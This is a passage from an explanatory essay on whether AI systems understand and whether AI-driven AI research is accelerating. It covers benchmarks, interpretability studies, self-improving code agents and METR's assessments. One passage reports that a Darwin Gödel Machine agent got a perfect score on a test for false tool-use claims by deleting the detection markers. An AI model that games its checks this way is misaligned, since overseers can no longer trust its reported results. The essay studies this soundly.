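People disagree about which score matters more. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* points out that commercial developers fit the surrounding software to each model, whereas ARC Prize chose a generic setup to expose weaknesses and make comparisons fair. GPT-6 Astra's standard score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, but its adapted score never fell below 96.7 percent, even with reasoning turned off. The gap between the two scores therefore seems to come mainly from what the model could retain between turns.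 The adapted score is more relevant to Good's argument, because a company that used AI systems as engineers would have no reason to restrict their memory.

The way GPT-6 Astra played also suggests functional understanding. On the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they won. Instead, the best models tended either to miss a game's mechanics or, once they found them, to play about as efficiently as people. GPT-6 Astra also wrote itself notes in a shorthand it made up during play, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should come next. One note reads "P=(24,20), empty, facing west".

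Practice could account for part of this. The ARC Prize Foundation believes developers had in effect trained their models for its two earlier tests, which used static puzzles. When Google's Gemini 3 worked on those puzzles, it used their standard numbering of colors, such as 3 for green, although the prompt didn't include it. The foundation deliberately made the private ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones, but a developer could still generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. That model would be good at games of this type in general, though it would still have to discover the rules of each new one.

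The games are also closed worlds in which the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize does not think GPT-6 Astra has reached human-level general intelligence, and says the test does not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

### Stating a concept and using it

A person who can define a haiku can usually recognize one. Exams rely on such inferences because they test only a small sample of what a student is supposed to know. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argued in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that this kind of inference may fail for AI systems.

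People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one well-chosen question will reveal the mistake. The paper treats an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels every relevant example as valid or invalid. A set of questions is a good exam for people if nobody with a mistaken interpretation answers them all correctly. A model has "potemkin understanding" if its interpretation agrees with the correct one on every question in the exam but differs from it somewhere else. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

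To measure how often models can define a concept but fail to apply it, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether examples fitted the concept, to produce an example under given constraints, and to edit an example so that it did or did not fit. GPT-4o, for instance, explained correctly that an ABAB rhyme scheme alternates its rhymes, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it correctly answered that the word did not rhyme.

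The models failed 40 percent of the tasks that involved producing examples and 40 percent of those that involved editing them. The reported failure rate for judging examples was 0.55, on a scale where 1 is the rate expected from guessing. Guessing gets half of such questions wrong, so this is an error rate of about 27 percent.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models' answers were consistent. They asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether what it had produced was an example. On a scale where 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61. Two models trained to reason at length were much more consistent. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. But DeepSeek-R1 failed 52 percent of the editing tasks, so a model can be consistent and still apply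 a concept badly.

The study did not give people the same tasks as the models. It relied on a judgment, based on examples, that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. The lack of a human comparison matters a good deal for some of the material, such as the examples of psychological biases, which were posts from an online forum that behavioral scientists had labeled. A person who can define the sunk cost fallacy might still disagree with the scientists about particular posts. Some students can also recite a definition without being able to use it. To address this, the study required models to classify several examples correctly as well as give the definition, but this improved later performance only modestly.

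The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with later ones. The results are therefore good evidence that a correct explanation did not guarantee correct use in the models of that time, and weak evidence about current ones. In partial contrast, GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of a game in its notes and then won by following them. But the rules of a small deterministic game are much more precise than those of a slant rhyme, so this success does not show that a correct explanation now guarantees correct use.

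### Proofs of open problems

In mathematics, people can set a problem whose answer nobody knows and still check the result. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven famous hard questions known as the Millennium Prize Problems. As many as 10,000 AI agents reportedly worked on it together, according to the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*.

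The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move, and the problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth must always stay smooth. OpenAI's solution constructs flows that start out smooth but do not stay smooth.

On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts from many fields of mathematics, including work on three other Millennium Prize Problems. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, had predicted in July that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years and would produce new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs.

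Klainerman considers such predictions irresponsible but accepts that many of the released results are correct. The systems also cannot have looked up the answers to problems that had resisted generations of mathematicians. The results are therefore strong evidence of capability.

It is less clear what the proofs show about understanding. A program can in principle find any proof that exists by trying every possible sequence of steps, which requires no understanding. But as Klainerman observed, such a search is usually too slow to be practical, and AI makes it feasible by suggesting promising approaches and changing course when one fails. A system that does this on a problem nobody has solved must have some way of telling good steps from bad ones. That is strong behavioral evidence of functional understanding, at least within mathematics.

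Klainerman thought mathematical understanding required more than this. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois later explained why, by connecting the existence of a formula to the symmetries among an equation's solutions. His theory transformed algebra, and mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original argument. Klainerman thought AI had shown that it could settle questions, but not that it could invent concepts like Galois's. He thought the Navier–Stokes solution, for example, taught little about real fluids because it depended on extremely complicated and physically unrealistic flows.

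People often fall short of this demanding standard too. Klainerman clearly understands the stability of black holes, but his own work on it includes a proof spread over more than two thousand pages, and he considers finding a shorter, more conceptual one as important a goal as any.

Galois's explanation applied to individual equations that Abel's theorem did not settle. This difference still matters for an intelligence explosion, because a designer with an explanation like Galois's would need fewer trials to find its next improvement. Klainerman complained that OpenAI had released its manuscripts with little explanation of their central ideas, so mathematicians will have to study the proofs to find out whether they contain ideas like Galois's.

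### Looking for understanding inside a network

A network can reach a correct answer through a general method or a collection of shortcuts, and researchers have to look inside the network to tell which. Beckmann and Queloz sorted the results of such work into three tiers. In the first, a network connects different appearances of one thing. In the second, it connects different things in the world, and in the third, it connects many facts under one principle.

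They call the lowest tier conceptual understanding. Researchers at Anthropic studied it in the model Claude 3 Sonnet by training a second network to break down the model's activity into a small number of active elements, called features. One feature became active when the model received a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or text mentioning it in any of several languages. It responded most strongly only to that bridge, so it was more specific than a feature for bridges or landmarks in general.

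A feature could track the bridge without affecting anything the model does. The researchers therefore raised the feature's activity artificially, and the model began steering every conversation back to the bridge. This is evidence that the model uses the feature to represent the bridge. The method has critics, and Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that the second network sometimes picks up statistical artifacts instead of features the model uses.

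The middle tier is state-of-the-world understanding, in which a network keeps an up-to-date representation of how things are. Othello-GPT, the small model trained on lists of moves, is the main example. Othello is hard to follow from such a list because a single move can change the color of many discs.

Researchers at first found the board in the model's activity only with complicated probes. This left open whether the model represented the board or the probes were computing much of it themselves. Neel Nanda and colleagues then looked for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, instead of "black" and "white". With these categories, very simple probes could read every square almost perfectly.

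When the researchers also changed a disc from black to white in the model's internal representation of the board, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. So it was using the representation to choose its moves. The model seemed to rely on the representation less near the end of a game, perhaps because simple rules of thumb work well when few squares are left.

### How a network stopped memorizing

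For the top tier, principled understanding, Beckmann and Queloz chose an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a very small network on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. This experiment used the numbers 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113, so 55 + 71 = 126 became 126 − 113 = 13. The researchers trained the network on some of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, without giving it any rule, and kept the rest for testing.

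The network soon got every training example right but did badly on sums it had not seen, as one would expect if it had memorized the answers. Its accuracy on unseen sums stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training examples, then rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It turns each number into an angle, as though placing it on a circle, and adds numbers by adding their angles. If *w* is the angle for one step around the circle, it uses formulas that many people learn at school:

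cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). For 55 + 71 and *c* = 13, *a* + *b* − *c* is 113 steps, which is one full turn, so the cosine is 1, its highest possible value. The network never has to subtract 113, because a full turn brings the angle back to the same point.

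With only one circle, neighboring answers get nearly the same score, so the network repeats the calculation on five circles, each with a different step size, and adds the scores. The table uses only two circles, and the second turns 40 times as fast as the first.

| Possible answer | Slow circle | Fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −0.61 | 0.39 |
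| 30 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.58 |

The slow circle barely distinguishes 13 from 14, and the fast circle barely distinguishes 13 from 30. Only the correct answer gets the maximum score on both.

To find out when this method appeared, the researchers switched off different parts of the network at different stages of training. They found that the network first memorized the examples, then gradually developed the general method alongside its memorized answers, and finally lost the memorized answers. The network's accuracy on unseen sums jumped in the last stage, when the general method was already in place. Someone who had tested only the network's behavior would have seen almost no progress while the method was forming.

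Grokking occurred only when training penalized large weights. Memorizing thousands of answers requires larger weights overall than a compact method for computing them, so the penalty favored the compact method. This resembles Good's argument that a machine would need meanings because they are economical. The result also suggests that a network with plenty of capacity and little pressure to keep its weights small may keep its memorized answers.

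The network's understanding is also fixed. If the clock had 114 positions instead of 113, the network would still wrap around at 113 until someone retrained it, much as Deep Blue would have kept playing by the old rules if the rules of chess had changed. Beckmann and Queloz call this crystallized understanding, as opposed to fluid understanding, the ability to discover a new principle while solving a problem. They reported that language models usually struggled on the earlier ARC tests, which measure the fluid kind. Scores from late 2026 have made that finding outdated. But ARC Prize can see only the moves and notes from ARC-AGI-3, not the hidden reasoning that the adapted setup preserves, so it has not shown what kind of mechanism produced the wins.

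### General methods alongside shortcuts

Large models seldom rely on a single method. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the total at roughly 92, others work out the last digit, and together they produce 95. Beckmann and Queloz describe such models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, some of which amount to understanding while others are shallow shortcuts or memorization.

The mechanisms can interfere with one another. In one study, researchers found a circuit that correctly follows the logical form of an argument. But the model was less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" than an equally valid argument about edible fruit, because other mechanisms, which respond to whether statements are plausible, outweighed the logical one.

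In another experiment, researchers removed the parts of a model that mattered only for particular inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically. The model's memory and its general methods were therefore at least partly separate.

A mixture like this could explain the potemkin results. A model might define a rhyme scheme with one mechanism, perhaps little more than recall of a textbook, and write poems with another. An examiner could then infer little about its poems from its definition. Exams work for people because the two abilities usually develop together in them.

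### Why neither errors nor successes settle how general a system is

AI systems have solved decades-old problems but have also misused definitions they had just given. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argued in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that people should expect this mix, and that neither the successes nor the failures show how generally intelligent a system is.

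One definition of intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. This capacity is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. But there are vast numbers of both, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. Suppose a machine scores 95 in mathematics and 20 at interpreting everyday scenes, while a person scores 40 and 90. If the two skills count equally, the person leads by 65 to 57.5. If mathematics counts for 70 percent, the machine leads by 72.5 to 55. Neither weighting is the right one, so there is no definite answer to which is more intelligent overall.

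Errors that look absurd to people are weaker evidence than they seem that a program has learned nothing real. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program gives it a completely wrong label. Critics took this as proof that such programs had learned nothing real, and in 2015 a group of researchers compared the programs to a Potemkin village. Later experiments showed that the programs were responding consistently to patterns in the images that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which don't show that humans lack general intelligence.

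Successes on tests mislead for the same reason. A high IQ score may indicate wider abilities in a person because certain human skills tend to go together. Those skills may not go together in a machine, so its score is evidence only about the kind of puzzle in the test. This caution also applies to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 or a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

The tests are still useful. Mancoridis and colleagues found failures across 32 concepts and several kinds of task, which is much more informative than a single odd mistake, even though it cannot place the models on a scale of general intelligence. A runaway depends on whether machines have the particular abilities that AI research requires, not on where they fall on such a scale. An uneven system might be brilliant at most of these abilities and still hold up the work by failing at one.

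Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that machines will surpass people at virtually everything. They expect people to remain better at some things as long as machines work so differently from people. If they are right, superintelligence in Bostrom's sense may never arrive, though a machine would not need to be better at everything to design its successors.

### Why the experiments do not reach conscious understanding

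All of these experiments examine what a system can do or how it does it. Searle's Chinese Room is assumed to give perfect answers, so no test score could count against his view that a program can behave perfectly without conscious understanding.

Evidence about how a model works internally does not settle whether it understands, either. A person with a table of cosines could carry out the modular addition method by hand without realizing that the numbers had anything to do with a clock. In principle, someone could do the same for every calculation in a large language model. Finding a representation of a bridge or a board shows that the program is well organized, but Searle's objection applies to any program.

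Philosophers who, like Chalmers, think the right organization is enough for consciousness have more reason to be interested in these discoveries. They would still need a theory of which kinds of organization produce consciousness, which the experiments do not supply. Intelligence is not a reliable guide because, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, its usual connection with sentience may not hold in a mind so unlike ours.

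Asking a model whether it understands does not help much. Claude 3 Sonnet normally said it had no physical form when asked about it. After researchers fixed its Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times the usual maximum, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its beautiful orange color. A model's reports about its own experience come from the same kind of network activity, so researchers could presumably change them just as easily.

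## Records of AI systems doing AI research

Good's loop needs machines that can design better machines, and AI systems now do parts of that work. The evidence comes from experimental programs that improve software by trial and error, and from AI companies, which have begun to measure how much of their own research is done by AI systems.

### Programs that improve software by trial and error

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. A user gives it a working program, marks the parts it may change, and supplies an evaluator, which is a second program that runs any version of the first and returns a score. AlphaEvolve puts some of the best versions found so far and their scores into a prompt, and a language model generates an edit. The evaluator then runs the edited version. If it scores well, AlphaEvolve stores it for use in later prompts.

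AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The method taught at school takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve also found a new scheduling rule that recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing power worldwide, and a better way of dividing up large matrix multiplications that sped up one component of the training of Gemini by 23 percent.

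AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so the last result is a small instance of Good's loop. However, AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training time by only about 1 percent, which implies that the component had taken up roughly a twentieth of the total. If every new Gemini led to one more saving of that size, halving the training time would take 69 generations.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI algorithms became about three times as efficient each year over the past decade, and attributes this largely to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs. About 110 savings of 1 percent each would compound to a threefold gain. A program that finds such savings with few resources could therefore do a useful share of the work without making a breakthrough.

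Also in 2025, researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, which applies the same approach to itself. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs for practical software, so the newer system tests each change instead.

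It starts with one simple coding agent. In each round it picks an agent from its archive, usually one with a high score or few descendants. A language model reads the records of that agent's failed tasks and suggests a change, which the agent then makes to its own code. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it still works, even if it scored worse than its parent, because a change that does not help at first may make a better one possible later.

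After 80 rounds, the best agent fixed 50 percent of a sample of real software bugs, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On a second benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a step that produces several solutions and chooses among them. The system improved only the software around the language model, not the model itself, and Ord expects gains from such changes to run out quickly.

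### What a score can and cannot replace

AlphaEvolve's evaluator compares the speed of two programs by running both, without representing why one is faster. This lets a search succeed even when the model proposing programs is usually wrong. If one proposal in a thousand is an improvement and each test takes a second, the search will find an improvement about every 17 minutes. If each test takes a day, it will need almost three years per improvement, or a thousand times the equipment to find about one a day. With day-long tests and the original equipment, a model that understood enough to be right one time in twenty would need about three weeks. Functional understanding therefore helps little when tests require almost no time or computing, but it helps a great deal when they require a lot, as full-scale training runs do.

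A score also measures only what its designers thought to include. In one experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine had to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have run tools. The test detected false claims using special markers in the agents' records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which disabled the detector without solving the problem. A person who understood the purpose of the test would have known that this was not a solution, but the score did not distinguish it from one.

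There is a further gap between improving at a task and improving at improvement. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, separate an agent from its "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes to it. They write one round as

X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = I⁽ᵏ⁾(X⁽ᵏ⁾; Φ⁽ᵏ⁾)

where X is the thing being changed, I is the improver, Φ is the feedback it uses, and *k* counts the rounds. If I stays the same, X can get better for a long time without the process becoming any better at finding improvements. Recursive improvement in Liu and colleagues' sense requires I to change as well.

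AlphaEvolve's ordinary runs leave the process that makes improvements mostly fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine is less clear, because its agents edit their own code, so an agent that gets better at coding may also get better at improving agents. But its benchmarks test whether an agent can repair software, and the agents could not change the rules for choosing parents and judging offspring. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) conclude in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve.

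### How companies measure the share of research that AI does

AI companies have a broader loop, in which people and AI systems work together on the next model. Code is the easiest part of this work to count. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. In an October 2026 securities filing, the company said that its engineers were each contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

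Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used such figures to ask how much AI speeds up research as a whole. If researchers spent half their time coding, and each line of code required a fixed amount of other work, then making coding instantaneous would at most double their output of code, because the other work would fill all their time. If output rises much more than that, AI may have sped up the other work too, or people may be writing a lot of code that they once would have thought not worth the effort. One reader of Kwa's post described the second possibility, in which a team tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

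Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, meaning that the model did that work on its own with only high-level human supervision. The company put the figure for February at under 1 percent, and Chan and colleagues give 1 percent for March.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which allowed it to rate far more than people could read. But a model may rate a similar model's work too highly, and it may miss guidance that a researcher gave in a conversation or worked out before typing an instruction. A bias that stayed the same every month would affect the level of the ratings more than the trend, but changing the rating model partway through could affect the trend too.

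The share also depends on what counts as work. Suppose a team completes 100 projects a month, all led by people, and then has AI agents run 35 small experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. AI now leads 35 of 135 pieces of work, or 26 percent, though people still lead 100. Anthropic's figure has risen too much and too fast to dismiss, but it doesn't measure the fraction of researchers the company could do without.

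Asking researchers may not be better. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, but METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI measures how often agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. In October 2026, agents finished without human intervention an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The kind of task mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only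 25 percent at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how the company produces such figures. An AI agent reads the records of each session, estimates how long the task would take a person, and classifies the outcome. The published rates exclude sessions with uncertain outcomes, so they apply best to work with a clear result, such as a repaired fault, and poorly to work whose value becomes clear only months later. If the November figures use the same method, they share this bias.

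Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. As they learn what agents are good at, they may hand over more suitable tasks, which would raise the success rate without any improvement in the agents. They may also delegate harder tasks, which would lower it. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, so the improvement on a fixed set of tasks could be larger than the published improvement.

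Other figures from September show how heavily researchers use agents, but are weaker evidence of what researchers gain from them. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and agents ran for 3.1 standard workdays for every workday of human labor. Both numbers include time agents spend on work that leads nowhere. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record, though the company had much more computing power to run them on.

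A more telling sign is that OpenAI's researchers ask one another for less help. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that the questions had moved to. People who take a problem to an agent instead of a colleague presumably find that the agent often helps.

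### What METR's time horizons measure

METR's measurements come from outside the companies and use the same tasks for many models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the evaluators first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then have a model attempt the tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The curve has roughly the form

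P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase every year. At the earlier pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon grew a little over threefold a year.

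A model with a horizon of 27 hours fails half of all 27-hour tasks, so it can't be relied on to complete one. If *b* is 1, the same model succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to about 7 hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes. These failures matter less if a company can easily tell good work from bad, because it can discard the bad work. Otherwise, the shorter horizons are the relevant ones.

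The figures for long tasks are also the least certain. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 a few months later was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. By then, models were solving nearly all of the tasks, so few tasks could distinguish a very good model from a slightly better one. METR has since added harder tasks.

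If METR overestimated how long every task takes humans by half, the horizons would be too long but the doubling time would be correct. If it overestimated only the longest tasks, the horizons would appear to grow faster than they did. METR also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes, and developers can most easily train models to do tasks with checkable answers.

### What people still supply

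OpenAI says that its researchers still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Its records of agent use are consistent with this. OpenAI sorted its agents' text by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating findings. Every category had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's study of about 400,000 sessions with general users of its coding agent, found a similar division of labor. People usually made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. People with more expertise in the subject got more work out of each instruction.

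AI systems may be able to choose questions despite this division. People may keep the choice because they are responsible for the results, or because planning takes few words even when an agent does it well. An experiment at Anthropic tested the ability more directly by comparing Claude's choice of next step with a person's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's judgment held up against the human's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Difficult moments are not a fair sample of all research decisions, and choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than choosing the project. But the result suggests that models can acquire at least part of what people call research judgment.

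Debugging is a clearer weakness. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve, though these can take the researchers hours or days. The model might fail because it can't form a correct picture of why the system misbehaves, which would be a failure of functional understanding. It might form a correct picture but make a careless mistake. Or it might lack experience that the researchers have, such as knowing that a particular machine always fails in a particular way.

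An agent's success rate does not show whether it fails because it is unreliable or because it lacks some knowledge or understanding. Suppose an agent succeeds at 25 percent of a certain kind of task. If it is unreliable and has a 25 percent chance on every task, eight independent attempts at a task would give it a 90 percent chance of at least one success, and a good test would identify the attempt that worked. If it can always do a quarter of the tasks but lacks the knowledge or understanding to do the others, more attempts would not help.

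OpenAI's figures can be used to check roughly whether agents fail only through random slips. If they did, at a constant rate per hour, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. A success rate of 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours would then imply about 21 percent on tasks of four to eight hours, but the actual figure was 35 percent. In March, the rate on the shorter tasks was 23 percent, which would imply about 5 percent on the longer ones, but the actual figure was 13 percent. Agents therefore fail long tasks less often than accumulated slips would predict. One explanation is that some tasks are well within the agents' abilities and others are beyond them, whatever their length. Another is that researchers delegate long tasks only when they expect the agent to succeed.

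The help people give an AI agent can also show what the agent lacks. Between about February and July, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI involved at least one human intervention. A researcher who types "try again" makes up for unreliability, one who explains an undocumented feature of the company's software supplies experience, and one who explains why the agent's diagnosis of a fault is wrong supplies understanding. Anyone with access to the sessions could sort the interventions this way, but OpenAI has published only their frequency.

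Studies of self-correction suggest that language models have difficulty judging their own results. In work from 2023 and 2024 that Zhang and colleagues review, models that criticized and revised their own answers stopped improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback they sometimes got worse. Some failed to correct an error even when researchers had told them where it was, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Liu and colleagues cite other studies in which reliable identification of errors improved the revisions. The models in these studies are old, and later ones learned through reinforcement to check their own work. Still, the pattern is consistent with the success of AlphaEvolve, which does not rely on its language model to judge whether an edit worked.

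These gaps probably have several causes, and a lack of understanding is likely to be one of them when agents have to explain an unfamiliar failure. In an improvement loop, more attempts and better tests can compensate for unreliability, and notes from past projects can supply some experience. A lack of understanding is harder to fix from outside, because someone who understands the problem has to stay in the loop.

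### Whether self-improvement has a threshold of introspection

In a July 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that the missing ingredient is introspection. They begin with John von Neumann's work on machines that build other machines. Von Neumann observed that ordinary machines make things simpler than themselves, while living things have produced descendants more complex than themselves. He proposed a "critical size" of complexity, below which machines build only things simpler than themselves and above which they can build things at least as complex. Good later used the same phrase for his own threshold.

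Von Neumann found that a self-reproducing machine needs two parts, a body that builds and a tape that describes the whole machine. Programs that print their own code have a similar structure. An English version reads: *Write out the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write out the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks."* A person who follows the first half as an instruction, using the second half as the description, reproduces the whole text.

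A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene makes this general. For any computable procedure Q that takes a program and an input, there is a program *e* such that

e(x) = Q(e, x) for every input x.

The theorem means that programmers can always write a program as though it had its own complete code available. It therefore guarantees that some program simulates itself, tries a modification, and adopts it if it scores better. Zhang and colleagues call this capacity to simulate and evaluate one's own operation introspection, and suggest that self-improvement can compound without outside help only in systems that have it. They expect gains in other systems to be partial, to depend on outside support, or to decay.

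Researchers have found only "quasi-introspection" in current language models. A model can report some things about its own behavior, but it has no access to most of its weights or to the mechanism that runs them, and a fixed number of processing steps for each token limits how much it could simulate. These limits explain why so many experimental systems depend on outside benchmarks and why those without them tend to stall.

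The weakest step in Zhang and colleagues' argument is from describing to introspecting. Von Neumann's machine follows the tape once to build the new body, then copies the tape without interpreting it, so it does not simulate itself. A bacterium reproduces in much the same way, and natural selection has turned its relatives into far more complex organisms without any of them examining its own design. The analogy with biology therefore supports the claim that improvement needs a description that can be copied and changed, but not that the machine must understand it. Kleene's theorem shows that introspective programs exist, but not that improvement requires them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge part of this, and call introspection a candidate necessary condition within their formal setting.

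The argument also depends on what counts as the system. A language model on its own cannot read its weights. But an AI company stores the weights, the training code and the results of past experiments as files, and an agent with permission can read, copy and edit them. If the system that improves is the company's whole research operation, it already has a description of itself and a way to test changes. It can train a successor and measure it, so it does not need to simulate one. Training takes much longer than simulation would and requires people at several points, but Good's loop does not exclude human involvement.

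Zhang and colleagues also prove that no program can decide in every case whether a change is an improvement. People face the same limit and rely on tests that are good enough most of the time. The practical threshold may therefore depend more on evaluation than on introspection. A loop can run without people as long as its tests reward what its owners want, and the agent that removed its own markers shows how early tests can fail to do this. Introspection would help mainly by reducing the number of trials, as functional understanding does elsewhere.

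### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

The most direct attempt so far to measure the whole loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, a small METR team reviewed Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

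The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The estimate also relies on models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models' scores alone could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but thinks the internal models' scores rule this out. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

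METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One of these may be a change in the kind of model. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that, on three of its four measures, two straight lines best fit progress since 2023, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for models that do not. The line for reasoning models rises about two to three times as fast. Such a change would raise the pace once, whether people or AI came up with the method.

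If METR is right on both counts, AI help has raised the pace of research to about 1.7 times what it was. This is more than one would expect from the work that Claude leads. If that 26 percent of the work took no time and the rest went on as before, the pace would rise only to 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times what it was. Most of the effect would then have to come from AI helping people with work that they still lead. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. That does not conflict with METR's estimate, which compares the current pace with the past pace, not with what the current pace would be without AI.

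In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, reading the assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold its safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration".

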